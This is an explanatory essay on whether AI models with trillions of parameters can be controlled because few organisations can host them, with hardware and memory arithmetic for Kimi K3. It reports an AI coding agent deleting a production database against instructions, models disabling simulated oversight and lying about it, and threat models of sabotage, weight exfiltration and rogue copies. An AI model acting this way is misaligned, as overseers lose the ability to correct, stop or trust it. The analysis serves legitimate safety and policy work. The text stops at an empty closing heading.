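# Can very large AI models be controlled because few organisations can host them?

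## Weights, hosting and loss of control

Large AI models answer questions, write software and operate computers by doing arithmetic on a very large set of numbers. The largest models need so much specialised hardware that few organisations can run them at full scale. Some people conclude that governments need to secure and supervise only those few organisations, and that the risk of people losing control of such a model is therefore limited. To judge that conclusion, readers need to know what a model physically is, what it takes to run one, and what losing control of it would mean.

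### What a model consists of

The stored numbers are a model's parameters. Today's leading models are neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple processing units. Most parameters set how strongly one unit acts on another. To train a network, a developer starts with arbitrary parameter values, feeds the network a very large number of examples, and lets an algorithm adjust the parameters slightly after each error until the output improves. The developer then saves the parameters to disk in one or more files, usually called "weights" after the strength of the connections between units.

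Running the finished model is called inference. The hardware turns a user's request into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer by layer, to produce the first fragment of the answer. It repeats the whole calculation for each fragment after that. Inference doesn't change the weights, so one set can serve any number of people for any length of time.

Weights are digital data and can be copied exactly. Whoever copies them gets all of the model's ability without needing the training data, staff or machinery used to produce it. The original stays where it was, so its owner may not notice. Even a very large model's weights can fit on a single consumer hard drive. One user's copy of Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is stored on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each, and one such drive could hold them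 all.

### Training a model and running one

A hard drive can store a model, but getting answers at a useful speed also requires inference software and accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as data-centre GPUs). The number of accelerators needed depends heavily on whether the aim is to make a model or to run one.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running one copy of the trained model takes only a few accelerators. A catalogue for Dell customers pairs Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* with one type of server, which uses Nvidia's B300 accelerators.

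A host is any organisation that runs a model on hardware it owns or rents. A host with millions of customers needs a great deal of hardware for inference because it runs many copies of the model at once to serve them. The phrase "run at full scale" can mean either running one complete copy of the model or running as many copies as the biggest companies do. Far more organisations can run one complete copy, which has all the model's abilities but can do less work in a day.

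At the end of 2026, very large AI models have trillions of parameters. More exact figures are scarce because companies that keep their weights private seldom publish model sizes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the public has limited knowledge of how developers build and safeguard the most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. The public reference point is therefore Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced in July 2026 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters.

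It was also close enough to the leading models in ability to represent them. In Moonshot AI's own tests, it scored below two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, and above the rest. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) ranks it second only to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that a model carries out largely by itself. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two closed models are larger.

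Parameter count is a rough guide to what a model can do. Since early 2025, improvements have come less from size alone and more from later stages of training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Moonshot AI says changes in design and training made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, Kimi K2, at turning computation into ability. The level of capability that corresponds to a given threshold in parameters or hardware therefore changes over time.

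### Answers, weights and hardware

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access to AI models, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code anyone may download and reuse without restriction. Control depends mainly on whether a person can get only a model's answers, its weights, or both its weights and enough hardware to run them.

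Most users type into an app or have their software send requests through an application programming interface (API). They receive only the answers, and the weights stay with the host. Kimi K3 was available this way before its weights came out. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* gives the API prices as $3 for input and $15 for output (the industry quotes such prices per million tokens, or word fragments). It puts the cost of the entire Intelligence Index, a battery of tests from the firm Artificial Analysis, at $2,437.41, so an outsider could examine the model at length for roughly that amount without having its weights.

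That outsider still depends on the host, which can read the requests, filter the answers, close the account, or change the model for everyone at once. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, but the altered weights still remain on the host's machines. A model is called closed when its developer keeps the weights and sells or grants access to the model's answers.

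An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. It is not necessarily open source in the programmer's sense, because most developers withhold the training data and code. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, free for others to download, modify and run on their own machines.

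A person who has the weights but no suitable hardware can still store, copy and share them. Hugging Face users have re-uploaded Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* under their own accounts, and those copies would remain if Moonshot AI deleted its page. Hosting platforms can take down these copies too, which deters many casual users, but they can't remove files from private disks. Lack of hardware may not be much of a barrier in practice, because anyone who can pay can rent accelerators from a cloud company.

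Anyone who has a model's weights and the hardware to run them needs no further permission from the developer. A hospital could adapt the model to write medical notes and keep its patients' records in the building. Someone else could train away the model's refusals to help with crimes, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers much easier with open weights than with a closed model. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anybody install it. "Open" and "closed" describe what a developer allows, so someone who steals the weights of a closed model can do as much with them as someone who downloads an open one.

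### What counts as loss of control

Definitions of loss of control broadly agree that it means AI systems operating beyond human direction, but they differ more on how bad things must get before the term applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act uses a broader definition, in which people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model.

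Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared these two definitions and argued that present-day events may already meet the European one. In one case they cite, an AI coding system wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Its users could not direct it reliably, but they could still stop it, so the stricter definition excludes such incidents.

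How strong the argument about hosts looks depends on which of these definitions is used. Under the strict one, a host that can still switch off its machines has not lost control, so a handful of competent hosts sounds like good protection. Under the European one, a host may already be losing control in small ways inside its own data centre. The most useful definition for the hosting question lies between the two. It counts as loss of control when an AI system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. This excludes a mishap that an engineer reverses in an afternoon, but includes a case where the host cannot stop the system even though someone else, such as its electricity supplier, still could.

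Loss of control also comes in degrees. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They derived a scale from these. "Deviation" covers events that are fairly easy to contain and cost less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in the four of the 12 scenarios that end in human extinction.

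These boundaries are not meant to be exact, and one dollar figure represents both the severity of an event and the difficulty of interrupting it. The scale is better for describing events than for measuring them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also uses levels, and it predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually more often than all at once. If that is right, the number of hosts probably matters most in the bounded cases, where containment means finding and stopping every running copy.

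Misuse is a different problem from loss of control, although the two can overlap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who or what is mainly responsible for the harm. In misuse, a person sets out to do damage, and the AI system may work exactly as its designers intended. In misalignment, the system pursues something that people did not intend, however good their intentions were. A criminal who steals a model and directs it competently still controls it, so the harm to victims, though serious, comes from theft and misuse.

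California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, makes a similar distinction. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), large developers must report two separate kinds of incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, and loss of control that causes death or injury. Good security for the weights can help with both, since it keeps out thieves and may also hinder a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere, but it doesn't stop a customer from misusing the model's answers.

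Some writers also count a slower process as loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes cases in which people passively cede control as AI systems accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence. The number of hosts has little bearing on this, because a society could hand its decisions to a model that runs in one well-guarded building.

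### Escape, resistance from inside, and release

The faster kinds of loss differ in where the model is running and who put it there.

A model might escape its host by getting its weights onto hardware elsewhere and continuing to run there. It could do this by breaking into other computers or deceiving someone into helping. An escaped model is a rogue copy if no person or organisation is in charge of it. It needs weights and hardware, as a human user does, so the supply of suitable machines and the vigilance of their owners both limit it. The argument about few hosts fits this case best.

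A model can also act against its host from inside, without moving any files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. These staged tests show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in normal use. How much harm it could do depends on the systems the model works with, the resources it can reach and the actions its host has authorised, so a model with access to its host's cloud infrastructure has more opportunities to cause harm than a customer-service chatbot.

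The danger of losing control of a model depends on how well each host supervises its own machines. Keeping the number of hosts small does not remove that danger, and securing the weights does not reduce it. Casper and Mindermann warn that the leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that their staff may struggle to verify this oversight.

Developers can also give up control by publishing the weights of a capable model, since some of the people who run it may be unable or unwilling to restrain it. Casper and Mindermann treat the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems as a separate route to loss of control. They cite the projects Conway and Moltbook, which they think show that existing AI agents can pursue goals with a high degree of autonomy, and even earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. The projects are evidence that agents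 can act autonomously and earn an income, but not that they could withstand a determined effort to shut them down.

Malice is one motive for such a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions people who believe that less human control over AI is desirable, and people who oppose restrictions on ethical grounds because they are emotionally attached to AI systems. It is very uncertain how common such people are, or whether they could direct a future system to undermine control. How they access the model makes a large difference. A host can stop an agent that relies on its model by closing the account, but stopping an agent that runs on downloaded weights and private hardware requires finding the machine.

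## The argument that few hosts make control feasible

It is much easier to find every machine that runs a model when few machines can run it. A government can also hold a few big companies to security and supervision standards that it could never impose on millions of private users.

Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place. Its parts come from research on governing AI through computing power, one developer's risk reports and policy statements, and press commentary on Kimi K3. In its strongest form, the argument has six premises and a conclusion.

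1. Only a few organisations have the hardware to run such a model.
2. Those who hold the weights can keep them.
3. Others cannot soon get the same abilities, whether by copying or by their own progress.
4. The model cannot keep itself running elsewhere.
5. The hosts control what they run.
6. Governments can see the hosts and stop them.

Therefore the risk of losing control of the model is limited.

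If premises 1 to 4 are true, the model and its abilities exist only in a few known places. This does not yet show that the model can be controlled, since a company could own the only copy and still fail to restrain it. Premise 5 supplies the missing step. Premise 6 adds a backstop, because a government that can shut down a data centre can end a loss of control that the host cannot, provided no copy is running elsewhere.

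The argument relies on six premises, which leaves a lot of room for error. If each had a 90 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only about 53 percent (0.9 to the sixth power). The premises are not independent, however, because a theft of the weights would undermine several at once, while strict government oversight could partly make up for a careless host.

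The word "limited" is also ambiguous. It might mean only that a model with five hosts is less dangerous than the same model with five million, which is probably right. The stronger claim, that the risk is low enough to accept, depends heavily on how well the five hosts do their job.

### The "big compute" assumptions

The premises about hardware and government oversight are older than today's largest models. In a Cambridge master's dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) gave the name "Big Compute" to a set of assumptions behind much AI policy at the time. Under these assumptions, powerful models are hard to replicate or hide because developers train and run them on large, expensive clusters of chips.

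Kembery saw three advantages for regulators. First, few companies can afford such clusters, so regulators have few to watch. Second, the amount of computation used in training gives an early indication of a model's abilities, which is why the EU's AI Act and a US executive order both used it to set thresholds. Third, computing hardware is physical. Kembery quoted a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues that calls computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", where "excludable" means that its owners can keep others from using it.

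Kembery mainly argued in the dissertation that this kind of control would become harder, and grouped the causes under the acronym SHADOW: small models, hidden models, augmented models, decentralised processes and open-weight models. For example, small models would give many more people access to dangerous abilities, and hidden models would escape registration and reporting. Kembery thought these developments were probable but was unsure how quickly they would come, and still expected computing power to be a useful point of control for the largest models.

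Two years later, the evidence is mixed. Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer, as Big Compute would suggest, but its developer, Moonshot AI, has made its weights public. Kembery had written that giving away a leading model's design, weights and training data without conditions would be "financial suicide" for a company. Moonshot has since given away at least the weights of a model close to the best.

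Much of the support for Big Compute also came from training, which needs far more hardware than inference. That support only partly carries over to an argument about hosts, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers containing a trained model substantially harder than restricting training. However, inference at the largest scale has, like training, historically required tightly connected clusters that outsiders can detect, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference. The study adds that networks that split the work among scattered computers are starting to change this.

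### Restricting access by choice

In one version of the argument, the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model. The best-known example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and did not put on general sale.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, explains the decision. In testing, Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore offered it to a limited number of partners that maintain important software, for use only in cybersecurity, to give defenders a head start.

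The decision was mainly about misuse. Anthropic attributed it largely to the model's hacking ability, and said it did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Concern about what the model itself might do played a larger part in an earlier step. Before letting staff use an early version widely from 24 February, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure.

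Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the system card, comes closest to using restricted access as an argument about loss of control. Anthropic judged that keeping the model off general release had reduced the dangers from outside use enough to leave them out of the assessment.

Six pathways to harm remained. In five of them the model stays inside the company, where it might do deliberately poor safety research, sabotage selected experiments, plant weaknesses in code, corrupt the training data of later models, or run an unmonitored copy of itself on Anthropic's machines. The sixth is that it copies weights to an outside server. Anthropic wrote that limits on what the model could reach were not enough to rule out any of the six. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", relying more on evidence about the model's behaviour and on monitoring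 and security than on the small number of hosts.

Restricting users is also different from restricting hosts. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use after concluding that new safeguards made this safe enough, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Anthropic kept a version with some safeguards lifted, Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Far more people could then send requests to the underlying model, but its weights did not become public. The argument about hosts is therefore no weaker for Fable 5 than for Mythos Preview as far as custody of the weights goes. But general release gives the model many more opportunities to act in the outside world, and gives users many more opportunities to push it into doing so.

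Anthropic has since restricted access to another model further. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz on the company's August assessment, describes a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that Anthropic intended to use only internally. This excludes all outside users but does not address the five pathways that run through the company's own work.

This version of the argument assumes that others cannot soon get the same abilities. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, reported that researchers at the security firm AISLE had used freely downloadable models to detect several of the flaws that Anthropic highlighted. Because the researchers had already picked out the relevant code, which is a large part of the work, this result casts only some doubt on the assumption. Nolan also quoted Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton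 Accountable AI Lab, who objected to relying on the judgement of a few private actors who are not accountable to the public.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that policymakers have focused too much on what a malicious user could ask the model to do. They are more concerned with what it will do when someone gives it a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfect constraints, which can go wrong as easily with one host as with fifty.

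A July 2026 industry letter in favour of open weights raised a broader objection, warning that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Many of the 235 signatory companies, which included Nvidia and Amazon, have a commercial interest in open models, but the objection holds regardless of that interest. A breach would defeat the premise that the hosts can keep the weights to themselves, and a hidden failure would make it hard for a government to know when to step in.

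### Relying on size alone

In the other version of the argument, anyone may download the weights, and the only barrier to running the model is its size. The trade news site Forkast made this argument when Kimi K3 came out, calling the model's size a "natural filter" that confines it to well-resourced actors and the difficulty of hosting it "a form of governance".

The website The State of AI had made a similar estimate shortly before the weights appeared, suggesting that perhaps a few dozen organisations in the world had the infrastructure to serve the model. This was a complaint that most people would still have to rent access from a large company, even with open weights. The estimate is rough, and it concerns serving customers, not running a single copy.

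In this version, premise 2 fails on the day of release, because anyone may then download the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to match access to a model's capabilities, points out that the developer loses its powers as a host over every downloaded copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that there is generally no way to monitor these copies centrally.

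This also weakens other premises. An organisation with enough hardware can run the model itself, so it doesn't need to imitate the model's abilities. A rogue copy would still need machines, but nobody would have to steal the weights. Control by the hosts now works only if every organisation running the model maintains it, including those that never told Moonshot AI they were running it. Governments also have to find hosts that they could previously have identified by asking the developer.

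This version of the argument therefore depends mostly on premise 1, and it could weaken over time, since hardware can become cheaper or more widely available while the published weights remain in circulation. If many more organisations can host the model in three years, a government cannot recall it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the point about recall in a July 2026 statement, although he opposed banning open-weight models. He favoured keeping advanced chips out of China, acting against large-scale copying of models through their answers, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Those measures would support the premises about hardware, copying and government oversight. He wanted closed models tested too, which suggests that he does not think having few hosts is enough.

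Size also limits hosting to organisations with money and technical skill, which are not necessarily cautious. A wealthy company in a hurry may be a worse host than a poor but careful university. In another article, Forkast treated Kimi K3 as a danger because anyone with the computing resources to host it could now use hacking abilities that companies had previously kept behind controlled access. Both articles start from the difficulty of hosting the model. Whether that difficulty is reassuring depends on how many organisations can host it and who they are.

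The argument for relying on size has some merit, because a few dozen hosts would be a manageable number for a regulator, and many would be cloud companies that governments already deal with. But the hardware requirement does not by itself make a host monitor the model or report an incident, so someone would still have to regulate the hosts.

### Three test models

Comparing three hypothetical models helps show which premises depend on secrecy and which on size. The first is closed and has 3 trillion parameters. The second has the same size and abilities but open weights. The third also has open weights but only 30 billion parameters.

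Claude Mythos Preview may resemble the closed model. Anthropic has not published the model's parameter count, but it says its security controls slow down any attempt to remove "multi-terabyte model weights". Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is close to the large open model, and Moonshot AI recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators. Moonshot AI published no smaller official versions, but DeepSeek released several alongside its R1 model in 2025. A desktop computer with enough memory can run the 32-billion-parameter version, which is roughly comparable to the small test model.

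The table shows how each model fares on its face, before any detailed evidence.

| Premise | Closed, 3 trillion | Open, 3 trillion | Open, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Few can run it | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. Holders can keep the weights | Yes, barring theft | No | No |
| 3. Others cannot soon get its abilities | Yes, for a time | No, if they have the hardware | No |
| 4. It cannot keep itself running elsewhere | Plausible: it needs both weights and hardware | Less plausible: it needs only hardware | Doubtful: ordinary computers would do |
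| 5. Hosts control what they run | Depends on the developer and any partners that host it | Depends on every host | Depends on every user |
| 6. Governments can see and stop the hosts | Yes, in principle | Partly: large hosts are easier to find | No |

The large open model differs from the closed one only in who may have the weights, but that is enough for premise 2 to fail completely. The small model also lacks the hardware barrier, which removes most of what remained of the argument. Unlike the other premises, premise 5 cannot be decided for any of the three models from size or secrecy.

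The small model would normally be much less capable than the other two, so losing control of it should do less damage. This holds only while dangerous abilities require a large model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, accepts that most countries and organisations cannot host the leading models, but thinks it is becoming less true that only large actors have meaningful access to open-weight models. His example is the Qwen3.5 family of February 2026, whose smaller models are available with official instructions and in compressed versions that people can run on their own machines. Gomes also argues that tightly restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may drive users to such models and to foreign or illicit suppliers. Governments could then see less of how people use AI, even if the policy was meant to keep it with a few visible hosts.

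## How much hardware a very large model needs

Whether only a few organisations can run a very large model depends mostly on memory. An accelerator works quickly only on numbers held in its own memory, so a host needs enough accelerators to hold all of a model's weights at once. Kimi K3 is a good test case because Moonshot AI published its design and several companies have reported what they needed to run it.

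### From parameters to gigabytes

One formula gives the memory that a model's weights occupy:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers have commonly stored each parameter in 16 bits. At that precision, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 2.8 trillion × 16 ÷ 8 = 5.6 trillion bytes, or 5.6 terabytes (TB). The host also needs working memory for the text the model is processing.

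Moonshot AI released the model in a much smaller form. During the later stages of training, it adapted the weights to a format called MXFP4, which stores each parameter in four bits. Every group of 32 parameters also shares an eight-bit scaling factor, which adds a quarter of a bit per parameter. At 4.25 bits per parameter, the formula gives a size of 1.49 TB.

The published files total 1,561 gigabytes (GB). According to the chip maker AMD (2026), about 1,446 GB hold 2.72 trillion parameters at 4.25 bits, and the other 114 GB or so hold about 57 billion parameters that Moonshot AI left at 16 bits.

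The number of bits per parameter is easy to get wrong. On Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, one commenter put the minimum at 35 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, which have 80 GB of memory each. Another pointed out that this assumed eight bits, about twice the real figure.

When one person uses the model, working memory takes much less space than the weights. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token (word fragment) to avoid recomputing them. Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers store more with every token, and the rest store a fixed amount however long the text is. The weights take 205 GB on each of eight accelerators, and AMD estimates that a text of a million tokens, the longest the model accepts, adds about 15 GB to each.

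### Less arithmetic, same storage

Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each step uses only a small part of the parameters. In 92 of its 93 layers, most of the parameters sit in 896 separate blocks called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the 16 highest-scoring ones. Every token also passes through two shared experts and the rest of the layer.

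The 16 experts used for each token are under 2 percent of the 896 available and contain about 49 billion parameters across all layers. The parts of the model that every token uses add about 55 billion, for the total of 104 billion active parameters that Moonshot AI reports. Each active parameter requires roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so producing one token takes about 208 billion operations. A model that used all 2.8 trillion parameters for every token would need 27 times as many.

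The design doesn't save storage, because the next token may need a different 16 experts in every layer. With many users at once, most experts are busy most of the time. AMD therefore says that all the experts must stay in the accelerators' memory.

A host with too few accelerators could keep some experts in ordinary memory, which is cheaper, and accept a lower speed. The hardware must read about 136 GB of weights for each token. Eight of AMD's MI355X accelerators, which can each read 8 TB a second, could in theory do that in about 2 milliseconds. A workstation that reads 0.5 TB a second would need over a quarter of a second, so it could produce fewer than four tokens a second for one user.

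### From gigabytes to machines

Data-centre accelerators usually come in servers of eight. Nvidia's B300 and AMD's MI355X each have 288 GB of memory, so a server of either has 2,304 GB. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out accelerators, calculates that Kimi K3's weights leave about 743 GB of this for everything else. Eight of Nvidia's slightly older B200s have 1,536 GB, about 25 GB too little to hold the weights.

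vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a widely used free program for running models, says that Kimi K3 can "barely fit" in one Nvidia B300 server, and that running it on B200s takes at least 16 of them. AMD ran the model on one of its own eight-accelerator servers and tested it on 1,319 school mathematics problems, with texts limited to about 16,000 tokens. This showed that the model runs correctly on one server, but AMD made no claim about its speed.

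Older hardware also works if there is enough of it. The day after Kimi K3 was released, Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran it on 32 rented H100s, although vLLM's list of supported hardware did not include the H100. Eleven minutes after the software started, the model was answering questions, using tools and reading images, and it could still accept a million tokens. Hyperstack reported a single run, which is little evidence of reliability over months.

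| Accelerator | Memory each | Number that would just hold the weights | Smallest set-up reported to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32, in four servers (Hyperstack) |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16, in two servers (vLLM) |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 16, in two servers (vLLM) |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8, in one server (vLLM) |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 6 | 8, in one server (AMD) |

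The H100 went on sale in 2022 and the B300 in 2025. In about three years, the equipment needed to host a model of this size fell from four servers to one. Models that were already published have therefore become easier to host. The newest models are not necessarily easier to host than earlier ones were, because models grew over the same period.

Some of the leading closed models may be larger, and the same arithmetic applies to them. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 5.3 TB of memory at 4.25 bits per parameter, which three B300 servers could hold. At 16 bits per parameter, it would need 20 TB and at least nine servers, still a tiny fraction of what a leading developer owns.

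### What 64 accelerators buy

Eight accelerators can hold the model, but Moonshot AI recommends at least 64, with very fast connections between them, and gives efficiency as the reason. Spheron calls the recommendation "a footnote", though it rents out smaller clusters and so has an interest in saying this.

The larger number of accelerators helps because of how hosts divide the work. With eight accelerators, a host typically splits each of the model's large tables of numbers into eight pieces, and all eight work on every token together. This gives each user a quick answer but wastes memory, because in AMD's arrangement every accelerator keeps its own copy of most of the working memory for each conversation.

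With more accelerators, a host can give each one a few whole experts and its own share of the users. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on speeding up this part of the model, lists 112 experts per layer on each accelerator in a group of eight, 56 in a group of 16 and 28 in a group of 32. In a group of 64, it would be 14. Each accelerator then stores far fewer weights and has more room for conversations. An expert can also process tokens from many users each time the hardware reads its weights, so the hardware does less reading per token.

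Based on AMD's figures, eight accelerators that split every table have memory for roughly 70 conversations of 100,000 tokens each, while a group of 64 that divides up the experts and users has memory for roughly 5,000. Computing speed and the network would limit both setups to fewer conversations, but the comparison shows why eight times the hardware can serve far more than eight times the users.

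According to vLLM, spreading experts over many accelerators can slow each user's answers because the network has to carry so much traffic between them. *Kimi K3: The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) notes that working memory is limited to the space left over after the weights are loaded, so the same model can have very different capacity in different arrangements.

None of this changes the model's answers. So Moonshot AI's recommendation describes what a cheap, busy service needs, and someone who wants the model for a single project can ignore it.

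### Shrinking the model further

Quantization means storing each parameter with fewer bits. It shrinks a model but lowers its quality somewhat, because rounding the parameters changes the results of the arithmetic. Moonshot AI limited this loss at four bits by including the rounding in training, so that training could adjust the other parameters to compensate. Anyone who shrinks the published model further adds rounding that this training did not account for.

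Unsloth, which makes software for running and adapting models, has published several smaller versions of Kimi K3. Its guide, *Kimi K3 - How to Run Locally*, describes one of 594 GB and another of 861 GB. Unsloth calls these "1-bit" and "2-bit", but they average about 1.7 and 2.5 bits per parameter.

Unsloth ran each smaller version and the full model on the same text and counted how often both gave the highest probability to the same next token. The 594 GB version matched the full model about 79 percent of the time, and the 861 GB version about 90 percent. Unsloth sometimes calls this "top-1 accuracy", but it measures agreement with the full model, not whether an answer is right.

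Another of its measures is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The full model scored 1.46, the 861 GB version 1.74 and the 594 GB version 2.58. The method of compression matters a great deal. A 619 GB version made by someone else, slightly larger than Unsloth's smallest, scored 54.56.

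It is hard to say from these figures how well a smaller version would do on a task that takes hours. If agreement on each token were independent of agreement on the previous ones, the 861 GB version would match the full model for ten tokens in a row about 36 percent of the time, and the 594 GB version about 9 percent. Almost every long answer would therefore soon differ from the full model's.

The agreement score counts every difference from the original model equally, although a different answer need not be worse. Writing "big" instead of "large" does no harm, but a wrong file name may ruin everything that follows. The score is also measured with both models given the same preceding text at every point, whereas a model working alone has to build on its own earlier output, including its mistakes, which it may correct or make worse.

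Tests on complete tasks would be more informative. A user commenting on Unsloth's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, the page from which people download the smaller versions, found the existing measures "unsatisfying" and asked for such tests. Another asked whether the smallest version could use tools at all. One user gave the same programming job, an animation of an aquarium bursting, to Moonshot AI's own service and to the 861 GB version. The smaller version produced a working animation, but a commenter noticed that the glass had vanished. This was only one animation, so it is weak evidence either way.

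A government that relies on a model's size to limit who can run it would need the smaller versions to lose whatever abilities make the full model dangerous. Nobody has shown whether they keep or lose those abilities.

### Running it on a desk

The smaller versions can run on expensive desktop equipment. According to Unsloth's guide, the 594 GB version needs about 610 GB of memory in total and can run on Nvidia's DGX Station, a powerful workstation, or on an Apple Mac Studio linked to a second device with 128 GB of memory. If there isn't enough memory, the software can read the rest of the weights from disk, but this is much slower.

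Unsloth's published speeds come from data-centre chips. In its guide, Unsloth promises about 20 tokens a second on B200s, and a demonstration of the 594 GB version on four B200s reached 36. Both are faster than most people read. But when a model works alone on a long task, its speed determines how much it gets done. Writing a million tokens takes about 14 hours at 20 tokens a second. It would take 45 minutes at the 370 tokens a second that vLLM reached for one user on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators.

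vLLM got there partly with a technique called speculative decoding. A small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Without it, the same hardware managed 118 tokens a second. The gain is larger for predictable output such as code, where the large model accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass, than for creative writing, where it accepted about 2.6.

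Linked desktop machines could also hold the full model. A commenter on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page recommended 16 of Nvidia's DGX Sparks, small computers with 128 GB of memory each, as the best option for individuals and small organisations. The commenter estimated that they would cost a little over $100,000 and draw up to 2,500 watts, about as much as an electric kettle. The proposal included no measured speed. It shows that enough memory is available outside data centres, but such a cluster may be too slow for serious work because the connections between desktop machines are far slower than those inside a server.

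### One copy, one company, millions of customers

Runpod, which rents out servers, considers a single machine with eight B300s suitable for trying out the model and for internal use by a few people at a time. Such a machine could be very useful to a research group, a small software team, or a person who wants a handful of copies of an AI agent working on one problem around the clock.

Serving hundreds of employees or paying customers takes more hardware and considerable skill. *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how the company Umans set up its own service without any special arrangement with Moonshot AI. Its early set-up gave each user a respectable 50 to 64 tokens a second but handled only two sessions per pair of machines, and the company called this "a lab result, not a product".

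Umans then turned to a common remedy, separating reading from writing. Reading a user's request takes a lot of arithmetic, and writing the answer needs fast access to memory, so each slows the other down when they share a machine. vLLM tested one such setup with eight accelerators for reading and 16 for writing. Nvidia's documentation for its Dynamo software lists similar-sized targets, such as 16 GB200s or 32 H200s for one copy of the model. A medium-sized company could afford such a system, though it would need engineers to keep it working.

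Public services need far more hardware. Even if every 64 accelerators handled about 5,000 long conversations, the most their memory allows, a million conversations at once would need about 12,800 accelerators, and a real service would need more. TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026) reported that within 48 hours of Kimi K3's launch in July 2026, requests had pushed Moonshot AI's own computers close to their maximum capacity. The company stopped taking new consumer subscriptions and reserved its hardware for existing customers.

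In *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, Shen (2026) linked the pause to China's difficulty obtaining AI chips. The developer of one of the world's best models could not serve everyone who wanted to pay for it, which is good evidence that few organisations can run such a model for the general public.

The shortage did not limit the model to a few hosts, because Moonshot AI released the weights about a week later and other companies could then run it on their own machines. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes releasing weights as a way for a developer to benefit from other companies' computing power. A developer short of hardware may therefore have more reason to publish its weights, which increases the number of organisations that can host the model.

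### What it costs and who can pay

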